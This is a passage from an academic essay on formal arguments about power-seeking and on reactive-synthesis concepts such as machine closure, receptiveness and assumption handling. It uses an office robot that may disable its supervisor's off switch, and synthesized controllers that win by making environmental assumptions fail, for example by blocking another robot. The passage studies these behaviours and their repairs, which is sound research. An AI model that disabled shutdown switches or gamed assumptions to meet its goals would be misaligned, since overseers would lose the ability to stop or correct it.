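The best-known formal results on power-seeking are statistical. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state in a Markov decision process as the best future reward an agent can earn from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and scaled to stay finite. To make claims about "most" reward functions, the paper considers every way of rearranging a function's rewards among the states. It proves that if two moves lead to separate parts of the graph, and the first part contains a relabelled copy of the second, the first move is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second. In the main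 example, the agent can enter a left room, a right room or permanent shutdown, and avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this bound to three-quarters. Shutdown is only one of the four states where the agent could stay forever, so another of them usually has a higher reward.

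The winning-region argument proves that, for one goal in one graph, every controller that guarantees the goal avoids certain moves. A single winning strategy that made a forbidden move would refute it. Turner and colleagues' theorem is a statistical result across goals, so a reward function that favours shutdown is consistent with it. Their result can be useful even when we don't know the agent's goal, whereas we can find the forbidden moves only if we know the target, the graph and the sense of winning.

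This difference matters for several objections. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as equivalent to shutdown, we can no longer infer much from counting states.

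The objection does not affect the winning-region argument, which doesn't depend on the number of states. If Dreamland doesn't contain the target, it is a dead end like "off", and the controller must stay out of it until it has reached the target.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street does not do it by luck, even though many rearrangements of their values would favour robbing her. Training and moral learning may make those rearrangements very unlikely. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, although we want to know what will happen given the choices those designers actually make. Neither point undermines a result about a known goal, but both matter if we want to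 apply the result to machines whose goals we can only guess.

Clark's argument about human override avoids the problem because it does not assume a distribution over goals. But Clark concedes that the argument gives only the direction of an incentive, not its strength, and so does not predict behaviour.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often run together:

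- **Goal realization:** Certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates the gap between the first and second. Most people who do pursue money still do not try to rule the world, which illustrates the gap between the second and third. Thorstad finds that neither Turner and colleagues' theorem nor the leading informal argument establishes the third claim. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent already seeking to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it does not show that an agent would seek this.

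These objections limit what we can conclude from a winning region. The implied constraint is stronger than goal realization in one respect, because it identifies moves a controller must avoid to guarantee its goal. But a real machine would pursue its goal under this constraint only if it treated the guarantee as absolute.

The third claim does not follow even for a machine with an absolute requirement, because how much power the goal requires depends on the graph. With the stairs open, the robot can guarantee its goal without affecting anyone. If many people can block every route, guaranteeing the goal might require taking that ability from all of them.

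Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* likewise distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many aims, but becoming one would take too much time and might not work. Gallow adds that we can make the claim that power is valuable true by definition, for example by defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without cost. The claim is then uninteresting, because cost-free birthday candles are never harmful to have either.

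Adding targets to a family never makes a particular target harder to guarantee, which is also trivial. The informative part of the winning-region argument is computing which moves in a given graph end the guarantee of reaching the target.

Gallow then examines an agent whose desires are random. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of two one-off options. With *n* options that lead to distinct results, it chooses any given one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and having more choices later. The third bias is the closest to option preservation. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes one at a time and may take only one. If its desires for the prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite with probability 1/10, so it will usually wait.

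This bias can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. But if the goal requires the agent to be alive at the end, and the safe option guarantees this, an almost-sure requirement rules out even one round, so the implied constraint excludes the move that the bias favours.

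Gallow's agents may also care about how they reach an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to gather resources, even if doing so would let it calculate more digits later. A reachability goal cannot represent this preference, because every play that visits the target succeeds equally.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The winning-region argument needs no general account, because each move either keeps the guarantee of reaching the target or loses it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The implied constraint does not require this either, since a controller that drops the reachability requirement also drops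 the constraint. But if the requirement is fixed, a state where someone might reprogram the controller to abandon the target is a blocking state like the corridor.

### When the goal serves a shared purpose

So far, the constraint has protected other people's options only by accident. It could protect them more systematically if the controller's goal were a step towards a larger goal that it shared with others. Suppose a robot fetches printer paper only to keep the office running. Unlike a robot whose only goal is to fetch the paper, it has a reason not to break a lift, because other jobs need the lift.

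The robot may not know which jobs will come next, so it also has a reason to preserve anything that many jobs need. If other robots share the work, it should behave predictably and leave tools where the others can find them. Lifts, free corridors and battery chargers are useful for many goals, so a robot pursuing only its own goal might seize them, while a robot that shares the work has a reason to keep them available. On this view, a machine with no final goal of its own might accommodate people's goals in general just by not obstructing steps that are useful for many goals.

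The first part of this argument fits the winning-region model. If the robot must guarantee the larger goal, that goal's winning region determines which moves the robot may make while fetching the paper. The robot then has to protect every option necessary for the larger goal, including options that belong to others.

The protection covers only what the larger goal requires. The robot may still disable the supervisor's switch if the office can run without it. If the switch could shut down the whole office, the robot might have to disable it to guarantee the larger goal. A designer can prevent this by making a working switch part of that goal. People outside the office are protected only if they happen to need the same things the office does. The idea of a machine without a final goal relies on this overlap, so it offers little protection to someone with unusual needs.

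## When a reachability goal adds no constraint

Some reachability goals don't rule out any moves. Suppose the office robot can leave the hall only by the stairs or the sticky door. It can then win from every state it can get into, so no move can take it out of the winning region.

A controller that starts in its winning region has no forbidden moves exactly when every state that a play can visit before the target is winning. If all these states are winning, no move leads out of the region. If one is losing, a play that visits it must leave the region on the way. The environment's moves never leave the region, so one of the controller's moves must, and that move is forbidden. In the templates of Anand and colleagues, the condition means that the set of unsafe edges is empty, though the progress requirement still applies.

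### Machine closure and relative liveness

Researchers in program verification have studied versions of this condition since the 1980s. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes a system by a state machine, which fixes the possible steps, and a supplementary property, which usually states what must eventually happen. The pair is machine closed if every finite run of the state machine can be extended, using only the machine's own steps, to a run that satisfies the property. The property then adds no safety requirements beyond the state machine's own.

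Let *S* be the set of plays that a graph allows and *L* the set of sequences that reach the target. Machine closure means that *C*(*S* ∩ *L*) = *S*, where *C* again gives the strongest safety property that follows. *C*(*L*) excludes nothing, because it allows continuations that are impossible in the graph. *C*(*S* ∩ *L*) excludes every play that, before visiting the target, enters a state with no path to it. The world with a start, a target and a pit is therefore not machine closed. Abadi and Lamport show that every property has a machine-closed specification, and deleting the arrow from the start to the pit gives one for this example.

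Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper use an equivalent condition, relative liveness, in *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*. A property is a relative liveness property of a system if every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a full run of the system that satisfies the property. If *S* is the set of the system's runs and *L* is the set of runs that satisfy the property, this means pre(*S*) = pre(*S* ∩ *L*), where pre gives the set of finite beginnings.

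Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper give the example of a server that answers a request with a result if a resource is free and with a rejection if it is locked. The goal is to keep sending results. If the server can unlock the resource, this is a relative liveness property, even though the server might reject every request forever. In a faulty version, nothing can unlock the resource, so locking it puts the goal out of reach. A simplified model can hide the fault, because both versions produce the same diagram if we record only requests, results and rejections. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper give a condition on simplifications that rules out such mistakes.

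Deciding relative liveness is PSPACE-complete when the property is a temporal-logic formula. For a single target on an explicit graph, a backward search from the target decides it in linear time.

In a finite Markov decision process, machine closure guarantees that a reachability goal forbids no moves. If every state that a play can visit before the target has a path to the target, a safe random walk from any of these states reaches the target almost surely.

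### When someone else has to act

Machine closure requires a continuation that reaches the goal, but that continuation may depend on the environment's moves. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) points out that this requirement can therefore constrain the environment, for example when a component has nothing left to do until it receives an input. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) stress that a system cannot control its environment in this way. For example, a keyboard program may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but it can't stop a user from doing so.

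Receptiveness is the stronger condition that removes this dependence. It requires that, after every finite run the system allows, the controller has a strategy that satisfies the property whatever the environment does next. For a reachability goal on a game graph, this means every state a play can visit before reaching the target is winning, which is the condition we started with.

Supervisory control, the field that Ramadge and Wonham founded, uses a condition closer to machine closure, called non-blocking. A system is non-blocking if every state it can reach has a path to a marked state, such as one where a job is finished. A supervisor may disable some of the system's moves, and the restricted system must be non-blocking. A supervisor can therefore make a blocking system non-blocking by disabling the moves that lead to dead ends.

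These conditions differ in an example with two states besides the goal, a hall and a terrace. From the hall, a robot can go to the goal or step onto the terrace, and from the terrace it can only return to the hall. The table shows how the result depends on who can open the terrace door.

| Who can open the door | Machine closed | Non-blocking without a supervisor | Receptive | Stepping onto the terrace |
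|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A colleague | Yes | Yes | No | Forbidden if the colleague is an adversary |
| Nobody | No | No | No | Forbidden |

If the colleague opens the door at random, with the same positive probability each time, the robot is allowed to step outside. If nobody can open it, a supervisor can make the system non-blocking by disabling the move onto the terrace.

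*Preserving Liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991) argues that avoiding all specifications that are not machine closed, as some researchers have proposed, is neither desirable nor possible. Some high-level specifications are simple precisely because they are not machine closed, and ordinary proof steps can turn a machine-closed specification into one that is not. The paper does agree that most reasonable specifications are machine closed, and that a scheduler without this property risks "painting itself into a corner".

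*Re: Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a post on the mailing list for the specification language TLA+, distinguishes specifications of how a system works, which should be machine closed, from specifications of what it does, which need not be. "Reach the goal" describes what a robot should do, so it may well contain an implicit constraint that the designer has to find.

### The coffee machine

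Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) give an example in which the hidden constraint replaces the goal entirely. A coffee machine has a coffee button and an emergency stop, and must meet two requirements:

- After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must signal failure at its next step or eventually brew.
- After someone presses the emergency stop, the machine must never brew again.

A machine that must meet both requirements whatever its users do can't leave a request open for even one step, although the first requirement seems to give it unlimited time to brew. If it lets a step pass without brewing or signalling failure, someone may press the emergency stop, and it can then no longer meet both.

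Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine must answer every request with an immediate failure signal. Their formulas allow one other response, brewing at the very next step if nobody has pressed the emergency stop yet. If the machine must first grind the beans, it cannot brew that soon, and their conclusion holds.

A requirement is a reactive safety property if every machine that violates it has some possible finite history that no correct machine could produce. Suppose a machine ignores a request for coffee forever. Its user may never press the emergency stop, but the possible history "coffee, no response, stop" is enough to show that the machine is incorrect. In a game, such a history leaves the winning region. A requirement is therefore a reactive safety property exactly when staying in the winning region is enough to win, which is also when a most permissive winning strategy exists.

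For requirements in temporal logic, their algorithm has four steps:

1. Translate the requirements into an automaton that reads a run and records which obligations are still open.
2. Extend the automaton to follow every possible sequence of inputs, so that it judges whole machines instead of single runs.
3. Delete every state from which no machine could meet the remaining obligations against all inputs.
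4. Search the remaining states for a cycle that would violate the requirements if a run repeated it forever. If there is none, the requirement is a reactive safety property, and the remaining automaton expresses it as an ordinary safety property.

The six states of the coffee machine's automaton record whether there is no open request, a new one or an overdue one, and whether anyone has pressed the emergency stop. An overdue request after an emergency stop is hopeless, so step 3 deletes that state and every output that could lead to it. The machine can then no longer let a request become overdue. All the violating cycles involved overdue requests, so step 4 finds none.

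Ehlers and Finkbeiner propose this check for debugging specifications. A developer who wanted a machine that makes coffee but specified one that only signals failure has probably made a mistake. Even a developer who intended this may prefer to state it directly. An older check for contradictions and tautologies would miss the problem, because the two requirements are compatible. The new check takes a lot of computation, since it is 2EXPTIME-complete for temporal-logic formulas, as is constructing a machine that meets them.

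The check would give no warning about the office with stairs, because the robot can go back and forth between hall and door forever, and step 4 finds this violating cycle. But step 3 already deletes the corridor and "off", which reveals the forbidden move. A designer looking for implied constraints should therefore inspect what step 3 deletes, whatever the final result.

### Removing the constraint

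A designer who finds an unwanted constraint, such as a robot's need to avoid its supervisor, can try to remove it by making moves reversible. If the controller can force a return to the previous state after every move, no move can take it out of its winning region. To make the corridor safe this way, the robot would need the ability to switch itself back on, which would defeat the purpose of the switch.

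Another option is to enlarge the target by counting "off" as success. A third is to promise the goal only on the condition that nobody presses the switch. The third option sounds more demanding, but the two are the same formula:

- If the robot is never off, it eventually reaches the goal.
- Either the robot is eventually off, or it eventually reaches the goal.
- The robot eventually reaches a state in {goal, off}.

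Each line is equivalent to the one before. With the new target, the robot can win from every state, even without stairs and against an adversary. The goal and "off" are in the attractor from the beginning, the corridor joins in round 1, the hall in round 2 and the door in round 3. The robot therefore has no forbidden moves. When only the corridor is open, it may still disable the switch but no longer has to.

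The drawback is that the robot can now succeed by getting itself switched off. If there are no stairs and the door keeps sticking, every winning strategy must eventually take the corridor. The robot may still take the corridor when there are stairs, even if the supervisor switches it off half the time. If the robot had its own off button in the hall, it could achieve the new goal in one move by pressing it, while the stairs take two. A small penalty for each move would then make switching itself off the best strategy.

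If a designer told the robot to prefer the real goal to "off" whenever it has a choice, the robot would again have a reason to avoid the corridor and, if no safe route were open, to disable the switch.

### Winning by making an assumption fail

The same problem arises whenever a controller has to provide a guarantee only under certain assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. The formula "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not.

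Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found this behaviour in the output of a synthesis tool. Two robots share a maze with two rows and three columns. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, assuming the other robot keeps visiting the other two. Both must pass through the middle column, so it would be sensible for the controlled robot to wait for the other to pass. The tool instead produced a strategy in which the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner as soon as it can and stays there forever. The other robot can then never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the controlled robot meets its specification.

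Two systems can also make each other's assumptions false by doing nothing. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, one component must eventually send a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and another must eventually send a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. If each waits for the other, neither sends anything and both meet their specifications.

### What the repairs cost

Majumdar and colleagues require the controller's strategy to be non-conflicting: after every finite history, the environment must still be able to fulfil its assumptions. This requirement is the relative-liveness equation applied to the assumptions and the controlled system. It depends on which continuations remain possible, so no condition on single plays can express it. A designer therefore can't add it by rewriting the goal and needs a different algorithm.

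On mazes of different sizes, the standard algorithm always returned a strategy that blocked the other robot. The new algorithm never did, but it was about ten times slower and its strategies were much larger. In a maze with 3 columns and 20 rows, it took 201 seconds and produced a strategy with 5,799 states, while the standard algorithm took 21 seconds and produced one with 64. Much of the difference in size arose because the standard strategy blocked the other robot. When the other robot could jump over the controlled one, which made blocking impossible, the new algorithm's strategy had 6,000 states and the standard algorithm's had 3,926.

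The method also assumes the environment is flexible enough to use any opportunity the controller leaves it. If the other robot had to recharge in one corner before going to the next, a non-conflicting strategy might still block it. Some problems have no non-conflicting winning strategy.

We can adapt the test to the office by asking whether a robot that is still on could remain on forever. The robot may not press its own off button, because "never off" would then certainly fail. It may enter the corridor, because the supervisor might let it pass. The adapted test prevents the robot from forcing a shutdown but still allows it to risk one unnecessarily.

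Bloem and colleagues (2014) describe a stricter repair, which is to accept only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the controller does. A designer can check this by swapping the players' roles and solving the game. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. It would rule out the assumption in the maze example, because the other robot can't reach a corner that the controlled robot never leaves.

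Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, instead rank controllers by how well they serve both the guarantees and the assumptions. The ranking has 14 levels, plus a trivial one that every system meets. A controller at the top level enforces both the guarantees and the assumptions. Lower levels include controllers that provide the guarantees only if the assumptions hold, but always leave the environment a way to fulfil the assumptions. The algorithm builds a controller that is always at the highest level it can achieve and moves up if the environment's behaviour allows.

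In the worst case, this takes doubly exponential time in the length of the specification, which is no worse than ordinary synthesis. But some levels are incomparable, so the designer has to choose between them. In the paper's example, an IT company must repair or replace a customer's computer, on the assumption that traffic jams on the way eventually clear. Two of its strategies are incomparable. One always delivers a new computer but blocks the road. The other sends a technician and leaves the road open, but the repair depends on the assumptions.

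For the office robot, the top level restores the original constraint. Suppose the guarantee is that the robot reaches the goal and the assumption is that it is never switched off. A robot that takes the stairs enforces both, so it must avoid the corridor. If only the corridor is open and the robot can disable the switch, disabling it also enforces both, so by this definition the most cooperative controller would disable the switch.
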